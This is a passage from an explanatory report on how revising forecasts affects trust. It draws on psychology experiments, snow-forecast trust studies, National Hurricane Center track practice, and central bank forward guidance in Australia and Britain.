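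The psychologists Sam Maglio and Evan Polman found that the direction of a revision also affects how likely an event feels. Collins's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making* describes their first study, in which 76 people on a university campus read that barn swallows had a 30% chance of extinction by 2050 because of climate change. The earlier estimate was 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Extinction felt 36% closer to participants who saw the estimate rise than to those who saw it fall, and 11% closer than to those who saw no change. These percentages compare ratings on a seven-point scale, so they aren't differences in believed probability, and each group had only about 25 people.

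Maglio and Polman ran ten studies, some of which measured choices. In one, described in the University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?*, they offered people at a farmers' market a free bottle of wine, either a cheap, safe one or an expensive one with a 15% chance of being corked. People were more willing to take the expensive bottle if the risk had fallen from 20% than if it had risen from 10%. An emergency manager who reacted the same way would prepare less for a flood whose probability had fallen to 30% than for one whose probability had risen to 30%. The manager could misuse the forecast in this way even while trusting the forecaster completely.

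The trend effect may damage trust later on, because a sound forecaster's next revision is often in the opposite direction. A user who was expecting 75% and gets 65% may mistake an ordinary update for a U-turn. It is harder to tell from these experiments whether a revision makes people think the whole subject is more uncertain, because the Oslo students had to name a single next figure, and anyone who had only become less sure could not show it.

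### What people think of someone who backs down

The Bonn employers penalised change, but other people have rewarded it. In *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, John, Jeong and colleagues (2019) studied 84 entrepreneurs at an American competition for start-up funding. After each pitch, investors asked questions and sometimes presented facts that contradicted what the entrepreneur had said. Twenty entrepreneurs changed their position and 64 did not. The researchers report that those who changed were 5.87 times more likely to reach the final, but this figure is a ratio of odds. With 22 finalists, it implies that 11 of the 20 who changed their position got through (55%), compared with 11 of the other 64 (17%), so they were about three times as likely to reach the final.

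The people judging were venture capitalists making a real decision, so this is better evidence about professionals than most of the experiments provide. But the entrepreneurs chose whether to back down, and the ones who did may have had better businesses. In the researchers' examples, the entrepreneurs were also agreeing with an investor's own suggestion, and the investors may just have liked being agreed with. One entrepreneur, for instance, had pitched insoles and accepted that the company might make shoes as well.

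John and colleagues then ran an experiment that comes close to a forecast revision. They told 311 online volunteers about an entrepreneur whose profit projection left out labour costs. An experienced moderator pointed out that profits would be 5% lower. The entrepreneur then either corrected the projection or insisted that it was right. The volunteers rated the entrepreneur from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Corrected the projection | Insisted it was right |
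|---|---|---|
| Should go through to the next round | 4.95 | 3.45 |
| Intelligent | 5.13 | 3.97 |
| Confident | 4.50 | 5.65 |

All three differences are close to one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of experiment.

These results are consistent with the Bonn experiment because the two groups of judges knew different things. The Bonn employers saw the size of a change but not its cause. The volunteers saw the evidence and knew it was correct, so an entrepreneur who ignored it looked foolish. They also compared someone who fixed a mistake with someone who refused to fix it. Nobody rated an entrepreneur who had included labour costs from the start, and that person would presumably have done best. Once an audience has seen the evidence, a forecaster who refuses to revise looks worse than one who revises, but the one who revises may still look worse than one who was right from the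 start.

John and colleagues also tested how people judge someone who changes their mind because another person disagrees, which is the closest these experiments come to testing reactions to yielding to pressure. They asked 645 volunteers to judge a person who had said whether capital punishment deters crime. In one version, the person then read about a study that contradicted their answer, and people who changed their answer got ratings for judgement 0.60 standard deviations higher than people who kept it. In the other version, the person learned only that another participant had answered differently, and people who changed their answer got ratings 0.70 standard deviations lower.

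A forecaster who revises after a meeting with a minister and cites no new data is in much the same position as the person in the opinion version. In both versions, people who changed their answer seemed far less confident, by 1.93 standard deviations overall, even when they had a good reason.

How people judge a change of position depends on the job. When 186 volunteers chose between two candidates for an engineering job, 73% preferred the one who had changed position after seeing contrary facts. For a job as a motivational speaker, only 49% did. Another study found that backing down helped a would-be judge more than a would-be politician. Forecasters are probably closer to engineers than to motivational speakers, but politicians often announce the forecasts and may be judged more harshly for a revision than the forecasters who made it.

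Most people seem to know roughly how changing their minds will make them look. In another experiment, 198 volunteers correctly predicted that it would make them seem more intelligent and less confident. People may still be less willing to change their minds in front of a larger audience. Of 816 volunteers who faced evidence against their stated view, 56% changed it when they thought one person would see the decision, and 51% when they thought twenty would. Paying them to look intelligent rather than confident made no clear difference.

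The reliability of this work is in question because Francesca Gino is one of its authors. In *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) say they have presented evidence of data tampering in four other papers that Gino co-authored, all since retracted. Gino sued them and Harvard University. Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's collaborators report who collected the data for their joint papers. Its entry for this paper lists three studies and doesn't show Gino as having collected the data for any of them. That is reassuring, although the paper presents five main studies.

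### Moral stances and forecasts

Audiences judge some people much more harshly for changing their minds. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports 15 experiments on leaders who changed their position, with more than 5,500 participants in total, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Some participants read that the leader had first taken a moral stance, and others that the first stance was pragmatic. The issues included the death penalty and same-sex marriage.

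Participants saw leaders who changed their minds about a moral stance as hypocritical. The researchers had also considered that audiences might see the change as courageous, or that the reaction might depend on the circumstances. Participants thought of a moral stance as a stronger commitment than a pragmatic one, and believed that leaders should not break it. Kreps told the University of Utah that leaders who take a moral stance look inspiring at first but "end up looking worse if they change their minds".

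Someone who says that the state must never execute anyone implies that no new crime figures will change their view. A forecast only reports what the evidence supports at the time, so a forecaster who says in March that there is a 30% chance of a hosepipe ban has not promised to give the same figure in April. A changed forecast should therefore be judged more like a changed pragmatic position than a changed moral one. But Kreps and colleagues' contrast between moral and pragmatic positions does not show that changing a pragmatic position is harmless.

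People who pass on a forecast can also make it a moral issue. If a mayor calls it selfish to ignore a storm warning and the storm then weakens, residents may remember the accusation and see the revised forecast as a retreat from a moral position. They may also blame the forecaster, even if the forecaster never moralised. This is an extrapolation from the experiments, which were about leaders' own views.

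Even when leaders changed a moral stance, participants did not think them less effective or less worthy of support if the cause was a personal experience or forces beyond the leaders' control. A blog post from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology advises people who change their views to describe the arguments that persuaded them, because an explained change is less surprising and so seems less hypocritical. Forecasters can usually do this more easily than politicians, since their reasons are often data that anyone can look up.

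### What decides which inference wins

The stated reason for a revision probably has the most influence on what people infer from it. People who saw good evidence for a change generally approved of it, while people who saw only the two forecasts took the difference as a sign of poor skill or as a trend. But this conclusion comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. A better test would show everyone the same revision and vary only the explanation.

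Large changes are risky when users have nothing else to go on. In Bonn, each extra letter of difference between a candidate's two estimates cut the chance of getting the job by about 1.2 percentage points. A forecaster could split one large revision into several small ones, but a run of small changes in the same direction would strengthen the impression of a trend, and in this case that impression would be correct.

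What people infer from the direction of a revision depends on what they already believe. Among the Oslo students who saw the probability of warming go up, those more convinced of human-caused climate change predicted higher figures for the scientist's next report (a correlation of 0.48). People may therefore find it easier to accept a revision as progress if it moves towards their own view. This evidence is indirect because the students predicted the next forecast and did not rate the scientist's honesty or competence.

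Users can judge a forecaster better by a record of past forecasts than by consistency. The Bonn employers relied on the gap because they had no information about accuracy. Twyman and colleagues' students had that information and put more trust in the better adviser. Someone who has issued daily rain forecasts for years can point to thousands of outcomes, so one odd-looking revision should make little difference to a user who has followed the forecasts. A forecaster of rare or distant events may have no outcomes to show for decades, so users have to judge each revision by the reasons given for it and by how far the number moved.

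## Weather forecasts: whether changing a forecast costs more trust than being wrong

The employers in Bonn and the students in Oslo judged a change without knowing whether the newer figure was right. Weather outcomes are known within days, so psychologists can compare the trust a forecaster loses by changing a forecast with the trust lost by being wrong. Burgeno and Joslyn designed their experiments to make this comparison. They found that errors reduced trust more than revisions did in all three experiments they published in 2020, and they advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency. Their data support that advice less firmly than this result suggests, because forecasters have to decide whether to revise before anyone knows which figure is right.

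### The school-closure task

In the 2020 experiments, each student played a 24-week game, advising a different school district each week on whether to close for snow. On Monday the student saw a forecast for Wednesday, such as 4 inches of snow. The student wrote down how much snow to expect and the smallest and largest amounts that would not be surprising, then rated trust in the forecast on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". On Tuesday the student saw another forecast for Wednesday and answered the same questions. That night the student advised the school to close or stay open, following a rule to close for six inches or more. The student then learned how much snow had fallen and rated that week's forecasts again.

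Students began with 120 points. They lost 2 points each time they closed a school, whatever the weather, and 6 points if they kept a school open and six inches or more of snow fell. They earned a dollar for every 4 points they had left above 72, so a student who closed every school would finish with exactly 72 points and earn nothing.

The forecasts came from four invented companies with names such as AccuCast. Two of them always repeated Monday's figure on Tuesday, and two always changed it. In the weeks that Burgeno and Joslyn analysed, Tuesday's forecast was exactly right half the time. The other half of the time it missed by 2 inches and fell on the wrong side of the six-inch line. These are the average trust ratings once students knew the outcome:

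| Forecasts and outcome | Example (Monday, Tuesday, snowfall) | Experiment 1 (363 people) | Experiment 2 (162 people) | Experiment 3 (158 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and right | 4, 4, 4 | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Changed and right | 4, 6, 6 | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Steady but wrong | 4, 4, 6 | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Changed and wrong | varied | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

In Burgeno and Joslyn's three experiments, being wrong lowered trust by about 0.4 points each time, while changing the forecast lowered it by 0.14, 0.20 and 0.35 points respectively. The standardised effect sizes (Cohen's d), which relate a difference to how much the ratings vary, were 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79 for being wrong, and 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61 for changing the forecast.

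Revisions reduced trust more as the researchers made them more consequential. In the first experiment, every error was 2 inches, but half of the revisions were only 1 inch. In the second, every revision was 2 inches, but half of them stayed on the same side of the six-inch line, so they did not change the right advice. In the third, every revision crossed the line, as every error did. The third experiment is therefore the fairest comparison, and in it a revision reduced trust nearly 80% as much as an error did.

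Burgeno and Joslyn acknowledge a different flaw in the third experiment. To make every revision cross the line, they had to let Monday's forecast match the outcome in the changed-and-wrong weeks (6, 4, 6, for example). Students may have given the company some credit for being right at first, which would make errors seem to damage trust less than they do. But those weeks could also have made revisions look worse, since the company had abandoned a correct forecast.

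The middle two rows of the table matter most to a forecaster who believes the published figure is out of date. In all three experiments, students trusted forecasts that changed and were right more than forecasts that stayed the same and were wrong. The effect size shrank from 0.30 to 0.19 and then to 0.10, and the last of these could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The forecasts in these two rows were the same in each experiment, so the shrinkage probably comes from chance or from the other weeks around them. Averaged over all 683 students, the difference in trust is about 0.2 points on the six-point scale.

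### Deciding before the outcome is known

That advantage goes only to a forecaster whose new figure turns out to be right. The third experiment also shows what happens when it is wrong. Suppose Monday's forecast was 4 inches and new data on Tuesday suggest 6. If 6 inches fall, a forecaster who revised gets a rating of 3.21 and one who held steady gets 3.11, so revising gained 0.10 points. If 4 inches fall, the forecaster who held steady gets 3.70 and the one who revised gets 2.89, so revising lost 0.81 points. Let p be the chance that the new figure is the right one. Revising then earns more trust on average if

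0.10p > 0.81(1 − p)

This is true when p is above 0.89, so a forecaster who cared only about this week's rating would keep the old figure unless nearly 90% sure of the new one. Burgeno and Joslyn do not make this calculation, and their data don't determine the threshold precisely. At the top of the 95% confidence range for the 0.10-point gain, the threshold falls to about 75%. At the bottom, the forecaster never gains by revising. Even so, forecasters who hesitate to revise may be right about how their audience will react.

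Forecasters have good reasons to revise well before that point. Students who left a school open when the chance of heavy snow was 70% would lose 4.2 points on average, compared with 2 for closing, so a forecaster who held back a revision to protect the rating would harm the people who relied on the forecast. One week's rating also leaves out lasting effects. The data showed a significant trend in only one of 24 blocks of forecasts, although Burgeno and Joslyn had expected distrust of the changeable companies to build up from week to week. Errors seem to do more lasting harm. In a road-salting experiment that Burgeno and Joslyn cite, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) found that inaccurate forecasts went on lowering trust long after accuracy had improved.

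The invented companies were also poor forecasters. Tuesday's forecast pointed to the wrong decision in 8 of 24 weeks, even counting the harmless weeks Burgeno and Joslyn added to disguise the pattern. Steady, accurate forecasts received ratings only around the middle of the scale. A weather service with a good record has more trust to lose, so revisions and errors might both reduce trust more than they did in the game.

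### How people use a revised forecast

Students mostly treated Tuesday's forecast as a replacement for Monday's. An extra inch in Tuesday's figure raised their own estimate by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised it by at most 0.13 inches. Few extended the trend. In the first and third experiments, 4% to 12% of estimates went further than Tuesday's forecast in the direction of the change. These students were predicting the snow itself, while the Oslo students had predicted a scientist's next forecast, so this result does not necessarily contradict the trend effect.

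Monday's forecast still affected students' decisions. In the second experiment, when the final forecast was 4 inches, they closed the school 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not. When the final forecast was 7 inches, they closed it 91% and 95% of the time, respectively. In the first experiment, students also expected a slightly wider range of snowfall after a revision, 3.53 inches compared with 3.35.

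People seem to take a changed forecast as a sign that the situation is uncertain and become more cautious. A forecaster who hides the change withholds that sign. But a revision is a crude sign of uncertainty, because some very uncertain forecasts happen not to change.

### Forecasts from a real storm

In their 2023 experiment, Burgeno and Joslyn used more realistic forecasts, for a snowstorm that hit the eastern United States on 9 February 2017. They analysed answers from 398 students, each of whom advised 130 schools. Revisions were up to 8 inches and errors up to 10 inches. Half the students saw only the expected amount of snow, and the other half also saw the chance of 6 inches or more.

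Each extra inch of revision reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7%, although the researchers had expected revisions to lower trust again. Each extra inch of error increased those odds by 15%.

One of the study's exploratory models suggests that the results are closer to those of 2020 than they look. When the final forecast was exactly right, each extra inch of revision raised the odds of a lower rating by 6%. With an error of 1 inch, this effect disappeared, and with an error of 3 inches, each extra inch reduced those odds by about 12%. Only a fifth of the final forecasts were exactly right, compared with half of those analysed in 2020, so the average favoured revisions. In both studies, revisions reduced trust somewhat when the final forecast was right, but their results differ for forecasts that were wrong.

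Some of the forecast changes were also artificial. The storm had looked bigger as it approached, so very few of the original forecasts went down from one day to the next. To get more falling forecasts, the researchers reversed the order of 19 of the 66 pairs in which the forecast changed, so the "updated" forecast in those pairs was really the older one.

### Why larger revisions went with more trust

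Burgeno and Joslyn's most general explanation is that people take a revision as a sign of uncertainty, so an inaccurate forecast seems less wrong to them. The range of snowfall that students expected did widen, by 0.62 inches for each inch of revision. But revisions also widened the expected range in the first 2020 experiment, where they lowered trust. The widening in that experiment was much smaller, so large revisions could still work differently from small ones.

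They also suggest that students were pleased to see a trend confirmed. Upward revisions made up 61% of the total, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the last forecast had predicted. Their earlier data give this idea little support. In the first 2020 experiment, average trust was 2.93 when the outcome continued the trend and 2.86 when it contradicted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

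Both explanations depend mainly on what students saw after the snow fell. But even before students knew the outcome, trust was slightly higher when revisions were larger. The odds of a lower trust rating fell by about 5% for each inch of revision. Students could have learned from earlier weeks that rising forecasts tended to come true, though a simpler explanation is possible.

Larger revisions tended to come with heavier snow, with a correlation of 0.67 between the size of a revision and the chance of six inches or more. Burgeno and Joslyn mention this to explain why closure decisions were better after larger revisions, since closing was usually the right choice in those weeks. It may also help explain the trust ratings, because students were asked how much they trusted the forecasts "to help you make your decision". If a forecast went from 8 inches to 14 and 11 inches fell, it was both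 inconsistent and inaccurate, but it made the right decision easy. The analysis of trust accounted for the size of the error but not for the amount of snow forecast.

The 2023 study is therefore weak evidence that revisions increase trust, but better evidence that they need not reduce it when the user's decision stays the same. Only 31% of its revisions crossed the six-inch line, compared with at least half in the 2020 experiments, and Burgeno and Joslyn suggest this as a reason for the different result.

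### Adding a probability

Students who also saw the chance of six inches or more gave an average trust rating of 3.99, compared with 3.82 for those who saw only an amount. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower rating by 13% among students who saw the probability and by 17% among those who didn't. Larger revisions went with higher trust, and each inch of revision went with a reduction in the odds of a lower rating of 10% among students who saw the probability and 4% among the others. These effects are modest, and the 95% confidence range for the overall gain in trust runs from almost nothing to a 35% reduction in the odds of a lower rating.

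Students who saw probabilities also made better decisions about when to close schools and when to keep them open, although the gain averaged only 0.06 points per decision. Closing was the better choice whenever the chance of six inches or more was above a third, since a one-third chance of the 6-point penalty means an average loss of 2 points, the same as closing. In 65% of mistakes, students kept a school open when they should have closed it.

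Probabilities probably have to be reliable to affect trust. Half the students in the first 2020 experiment also saw probabilities, ranging from 30% to 60%, but heavy snow followed half the time whatever the probability. Seeing these figures had no detectable effect on trust. For the 2023 study, the researchers adjusted the figures so that, for instance, heavy snow fell in about 70% of the cases with a 70% forecast.

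The original forecasts were not as well calibrated. Whenever they put the chance of six inches or more between 65% and 94%, six inches or more fell. This is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems, because all the forecasts were for the same storm, and a storm that turns out stronger than expected will make every local forecast look too low. But a user would see the same misses either way, and would need records from many other storms to tell bad luck in one storm from a persistent fault.

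Joslyn's group has found similar benefits from giving probabilities for other hazards. Burgeno and Joslyn report that people in the road-salting experiment trusted temperature forecasts more and made better decisions when they also saw the chance of freezing. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found that adding probabilities preserved trust better than reducing the number of false alarms. The 2023 experiment could not show whether people see a change in a probability alone as less of a correction, because every student who saw a probability also saw a single figure that could change.

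### Words and rival forecasts

Losee and Joslyn (2018) varied how consistent successive thunderstorm and snow forecasts were and found that people trusted consistent ones more. According to Burgeno and Joslyn, some of the changes were in words, such as from a "dusting of snow" to "several inches". So people can lose trust when the wording of a forecast changes, not only when a number changes slightly.

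Disagreement between sources seems to do less harm. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021), in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, showed 349 students two companies' snow forecasts side by side. Before learning the outcome, students trusted a forecast slightly less when the other company disagreed with it, rating it 2.95 on average instead of 3.11. They were also less confident in their decisions and chose to close schools more often, 63% of the time instead of 57%. Once they knew how much snow had fallen, disagreement had no significant overall effect on trust, while average trust was 3.51 for accurate forecasts and 2.40 for inaccurate ones.

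When the two forecasts came from different companies, students roughly averaged them, leaning slightly towards the higher one. They had relied almost entirely on the newer figure when one company updated its own forecast. People therefore seem to understand that an update replaces the old forecast, while a rival forecast is a second opinion. The average student in Su and colleagues' experiment finished with 72.28 points, almost exactly the score for closing every school, so these students were not expert users of forecasts.

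### How hurricane forecasters change a track

Zelinsky and Pasch (2023), in *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction*, teach forecasters at the National Hurricane Center in Miami that the previous official track should strongly constrain the next one, and that they should normally change it in small steps. They say a big change puts credibility at risk because the forecaster may then have to go back to the original track. The Center's slang for a track that swings from side to side is "windshield wipering".

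Forecasters usually start from an average of several computer models and compare it with their last official forecast. Their forecasts lag partly because the Center publishes three hours after each six-hour cycle begins, but the main model runs for that cycle arrive one to four hours later. Forecasters therefore take an earlier run and shift it to match the storm's current position. They also usually wait several hours before announcing that a storm has changed course, because its centre can wobble without changing the storm's general direction. Zelinsky and Pasch say the Center prefers lagging events a little to moving its forecast back and forth.

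At noon UTC on 6 July 2005, the official track for Hurricane Dennis reached the coast in the far west of the Florida Panhandle, close to the average of the models. Six hours later the models had shifted sharply west towards New Orleans, but forecasters moved the official track only as far as Alabama. They changed it little in the next cycle. By 6 a.m. on 7 July most of the models had swung back east, which left the official track near the middle of them and very close to the path Dennis eventually took. If the forecasters had followed the models, they would have alarmed New Orleans and then cancelled the alarm within about twelve hours.

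People who teach the method chose the example of Hurricane Dennis, which favours it. If the storm had gone farther west, as the models predicted, the same small change to the forecast would have left New Orleans with less warning. In the Seattle windstorm of 2016, the models began predicting a weaker storm and continued to do so, so keeping the old warning only prolonged the error.

A forecaster can move a forecast less than the models do without smoothing it. Suppose the latest run moves a hurricane's predicted landfall 100 miles west, but in past cases the next run has reversed 60 miles of such a shift on average. The new evidence then justifies moving the official forecast by only 40 miles. A forecaster who moves it 20 miles to avoid looking changeable is smoothing, and withholds the other 20 miles of the justified change from the public. Forecasters who move it 40 miles and those who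 move it 20 both look cautious from outside, but Nordhaus's test could help to tell them apart.

Some evidence suggests that the National Hurricane Center's caution about revising forecasts does little harm to their accuracy on average. *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* (Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues, 2024) reports that the official forecasts match or beat the best computer models in both accuracy and consistency. The researchers work at or with the Center, and the comparison does not show whether the forecasts would be even better if forecasters ignored continuity with earlier ones. But it makes it unlikely that the Center is giving up much accuracy to look steady.

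The snow experiments do not refute the Center's concern about credibility either. Students saw only two forecasts a week, so no forecast changed and then changed back. The nearest equivalent was the changed-and-wrong forecast in the third experiment, where the company replaced a correct figure with a wrong one, and students trusted those forecasts least.

Forecasters may also be more willing to raise a forecast than to lower it. Burgeno and Joslyn mention unpublished interviews with Weather Service forecasters in Seattle, which suggest that forecasters are more likely to hold back a downgrade for the sake of consistency. This evidence is anecdotal, but the tendency is plausible, because dropping a warning too early can lead to deaths, while keeping it too long mostly wastes money and causes inconvenience.

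### The official case for consistency

Burgeno and Joslyn trace the official preference for consistency to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and its 2016 guide to best practice. The summary in NOAA's *Risk Communication Report* lists seven practices, and none of them is to keep a number unchanged. The closest is to work with trusted sources, because people look for confirmation from several of them before deciding what to do. This is a reason for a weather office, a television station and a county to agree with one another on a given day, but not for Tuesday's forecast to match Monday's. The same guide requires staff to update information for decision-makers during a long crisis.

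*Is a Consistent Message Achievable?*, an article in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*, observes that researchers and practitioners both call consistent messages critical, but that neither group offers systematic evidence. One problem is that "consistency" can mean several things. Burgeno and Joslyn accept that using the same terms and layout every day helps people find and understand information, but a forecaster can keep those the same while changing the forecast itself. If an agency asks only for "consistency", its staff have to guess which kind it wants.

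### Emergency managers and other officials

None of these experiments tested emergency managers, whose decisions are more complicated than the students'. School administrators told Su and colleagues that they also consider road conditions, public transport, the effect on students and whether other schools are closing. An administrator who sees the forecast drop from 7 inches to 5 may keep the schools closed because the buses are already cancelled. The revision could still leave the administrator with an expensive closure to defend.

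NOAA advises its offices to build relationships with emergency managers well before a storm, so the managers may also know the forecasters personally. Regular contact could make managers more tolerant of revisions, but it could also make a late, unexplained revision seem worse.

Elder and colleagues (2007) studied African Americans who did not evacuate New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. According to Burgeno and Joslyn's summary, conflicting evacuation orders made the storm seem less severe and contributed to people staying. In the snow experiments, by contrast, changing forecasts made people more cautious. This may be because the New Orleans orders gave conflicting instructions, while the snow forecasts gave only different predictions. Burgeno and Joslyn suspect that people tolerate inconsistent advice less well than inconsistent forecasts. If they are right, an emergency manager who passes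 on each new storm track may lose less trust than one who changes the evacuation order each time the track moves.

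## Central bank forecasts: when a forecast is heard as a promise

A central bank can change inflation by publishing a forecast of it, whereas revising a hurricane's forecast track does not change the storm's path. Central banks try to keep inflation near a target, usually 2%, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate that affects the cost of mortgages and business loans. If employers and unions believe a forecast of 2% inflation, they will tend to agree pay rises consistent with it, which helps the forecast come true.

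A forecast of the interest rate itself works faster. The rate on a three-year loan depends roughly on the average short-term rate that lenders expect over those three years. If they expect 0.1% throughout, the average is 0.1%, but if they expect 0.1% in the first year, 1% in the second and 2% in the third, it is about 1%. A central bank that persuades lenders its rate will stay low therefore makes borrowing cheaper at once. A central bank's public statement about the likely future course of its interest rate is usually called forward guidance.

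Guidance is meant to make people borrow and invest, so a revision can hurt the people who did what the bank wanted. A school district is finished with a snow forecast by the end of the week, but a household that took out a 25-year mortgage still has it when the rate forecast changes. Unlike a weather service, a central bank also controls what it is forecasting, so when it says it expects to leave its interest rate unchanged, a sensible listener may well hear a statement of intent.

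### Forecasts and commitments

In 2012, Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans, Jonas Fisher and Alejandro Justiniano, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, named two kinds of guidance. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the interest rate that would suit it. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast, commits the bank to a future action even if it later prefers to act differently.

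Suppose a bank announces in January that it expects to keep its rate at 1% for two years, and inflation jumps in the spring. If the statement was Delphic, the bank should raise the rate. Doing so would break no promise, because the forecast was based on low inflation. If the statement was Odyssean, the bank should hold the rate at 1% until the two years are up.

The same words can also push people in opposite directions. If a company takes a statement that rates will stay low for years as Delphic, it hears bad news about the economy and might postpone a new factory. An Odyssean statement is good news for borrowers, because rates will stay low even after the economy has recovered. A central bank fighting a slump gains more if people hear a promise, but it would like to stay free to change course, as it could with a forecast. That may be one reason why it is often unclear whether real guidance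 is a forecast or a promise.

Guidance usually contains a condition for raising rates, such as inflation reaching its target, and an estimate of when that will happen. A newspaper can put the date in a headline, and a borrower can use it to choose a mortgage. The condition is harder to print and use, so people tend to leave it out as they pass the message on.

### Australia and 2024

In November 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its main interest rate, the cash rate, to 0.10% and said it did not expect to raise it for at least three years. It forecast that at the end of 2022 unemployment would be about 6% and underlying inflation, which leaves out the largest price changes, would be only 1.5%. In February 2021 its board said it would not raise the cash rate until actual inflation was sustainably within the target range of 2% to 3%, which it did not expect "until 2024 at the earliest".

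The February statement combined a promise not to raise rates until inflation reached the target range with a forecast that this would take until 2024. Many Australians heard a promise not to raise rates until 2024.

They had some reason to hear a promise, because the bank was also buying government bonds to hold the yield on three-year debt at 0.10%. By 2021 the target applied to a bond that matured in April 2024. Spending heavily to hold that yield down made the bank look committed to low rates until then, whatever conditions its statements contained.

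The economy recovered much faster than the bank had forecast. In late October 2021, after higher inflation figures, the bond's yield rose far above the target, and the bank did not defend the target. The board formally dropped it on 2 November. On 3 May 2022 it raised the cash rate to 0.35%, at least twenty months earlier than the guidance had suggested. By then unemployment was about 4% and underlying inflation was 3.7%, so the board had arguably kept its promise, although its forecast had failed. That distinction would have reassured few borrowers. The cash rate reached 4.35% in November 2023. On a loan of A$600,000, a rise of 4.25 percentage points adds A$25,500 a year in interest if the lender passes all of it on.

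Philip Lowe, then the bank's governor, apologised at a Senate hearing in November 2022 to people who had borrowed because of the guidance and regretted it. The bank reviewed both policies that year. In its review of the yield target, it admitted that the exit had been disorderly and had damaged its reputation. In its review of forward guidance, it admitted that the public had focused on the date rather than the conditions. The board decided that it would not always give guidance, and that in normal times any guidance would usually be qualitative.

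The effect of the revision is hard to separate from that of the rate rises. Borrowers would have been unhappy about a jump of more than four percentage points even if the bank had never mentioned 2024. But the guidance gave them someone to blame, and they accused the bank of breaking a promise rather than of making a wrong forecast. The students in Twyman and colleagues' study judged motives and accuracy separately, and a forecaster who appears to break a promise can lose trust in both.

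### Britain's 7% threshold

The Australian case might suggest that a bank should publish only the condition, without a date. The Bank of England had tried something similar in August 2013, soon after Mark Carney became governor. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the rate, said it intended not to raise the rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. The commitment would lapse if the committee expected inflation to be 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months' time, if the public no longer expected inflation to stay near the target, or if low rates endangered the financial system. Carney stressed that 7% was a threshold for considering a rise and would not trigger one automatically.

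The bank also published an unemployment forecast, which implied that the rate would take about three years to fall to 7%. Anyone could combine the threshold with the forecast to get a date, the second half of 2016. Unemployment fell much faster than the bank expected, as companies hired more staff while output per worker hardly grew. The rate was 6.9% in the three months to February 2014, roughly six months after the forecast.

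The committee had already replaced the threshold that February with a looser description of how much spare capacity the economy had. It didn't raise the rate. In June Carney hinted that a rise might come sooner than markets expected, and Pat McFadden, a member of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, compared the bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". The bank cut the rate in 2016 and didn't raise it until November 2017.

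So the Bank of England kept its commitment and was still mocked for inconsistency. The rate stayed low past 2016, so borrowers who had planned on low rates until then did not face an early rise. The Bank's error was in forecasting when the condition would be met. Users will turn a condition into a date even if the bank does not, so a condition protects a bank's credibility only as well as the bank can forecast when it will be met.

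### What people do with the next forecast

Neither case can show how much less people used the banks' later forecasts. McMahon and Rholes tested this in *Building Central Bank Credibility* (2024), using an online experiment with American volunteers. Each person saw three years of an invented central bank's quarterly inflation forecasts next to actual inflation, and then forecast inflation for the next quarter. They then saw the bank's forecast for that quarter and could change their own. The payment for a forecast halved with every percentage point of error, so people had a reason to use the bank's figure if they thought it was accurate.

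The experiment measured trust by how far people moved towards the bank:

weight on the bank = (second forecast − first forecast) ÷ (bank's forecast − first forecast)

Someone who forecasts 2%, sees the bank forecast 3% and revises to 2.6% has given the bank's forecast a weight of 60%. That weight measures how much the person relies on the bank, not how much they say they trust it. In theory, the right weight is β ÷ (α + β), where β is the precision of the bank's forecasts and α is the precision of the person's own. If the bank is three times as precise, the weight should be 75%.

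The records differed in how large the bank's errors were and in when they happened. Errors are averages in percentage points.

| Bank's record | Year 1 error | Year 2 error | Year 3 error | Weight on next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, great | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 71% |
| Steady, good | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Steady, moderate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 58% |
| Steady, bad | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 60% |
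| Steady, terrible | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 47% |
| Improving | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 64% |
| Worsening | 0.13 | 0.65 | 1.71 | 11% |

Among the steady banks, accuracy mattered less than it should have. When errors were thirteen times as large, the weight people gave the bank's forecast fell only from 71% to 47%, and the drop between "good" and "terrible" banks could be due to chance. McMahon and Rholes think people misjudged their own forecasts, because among these 528 people, those who were less sure of their first answer did not rely more on the bank, though they should have.

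The timing of the errors mattered far more. The improving, worsening and "bad" banks had the same average error over the three years, yet people gave the worsening bank a weight of 11% and the other two about 60% each. They also relied on the worsening bank much less than on the "terrible" bank, whose average error was twice as large. The pattern was the same when the bank had overestimated inflation instead of underestimating it, and when people forecast average inflation over the next three years. People based an estimated 98% of their judgement of the worsening bank on its last four quarters, compared with about 68% for the improving bank.

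McMahon and Rholes call this recency bias, since people would have rated the three banks equally if they had given all twelve quarters the same weight. "Bias" may be too harsh, because the study built each record so that the bank's next forecast would have about the same error as its forecasts in the final year. People who judged the worsening bank by its last four quarters were using the best guide they had. Outside the study, too, a forecaster who has just been wrong four times in a row may not have understood what changed.

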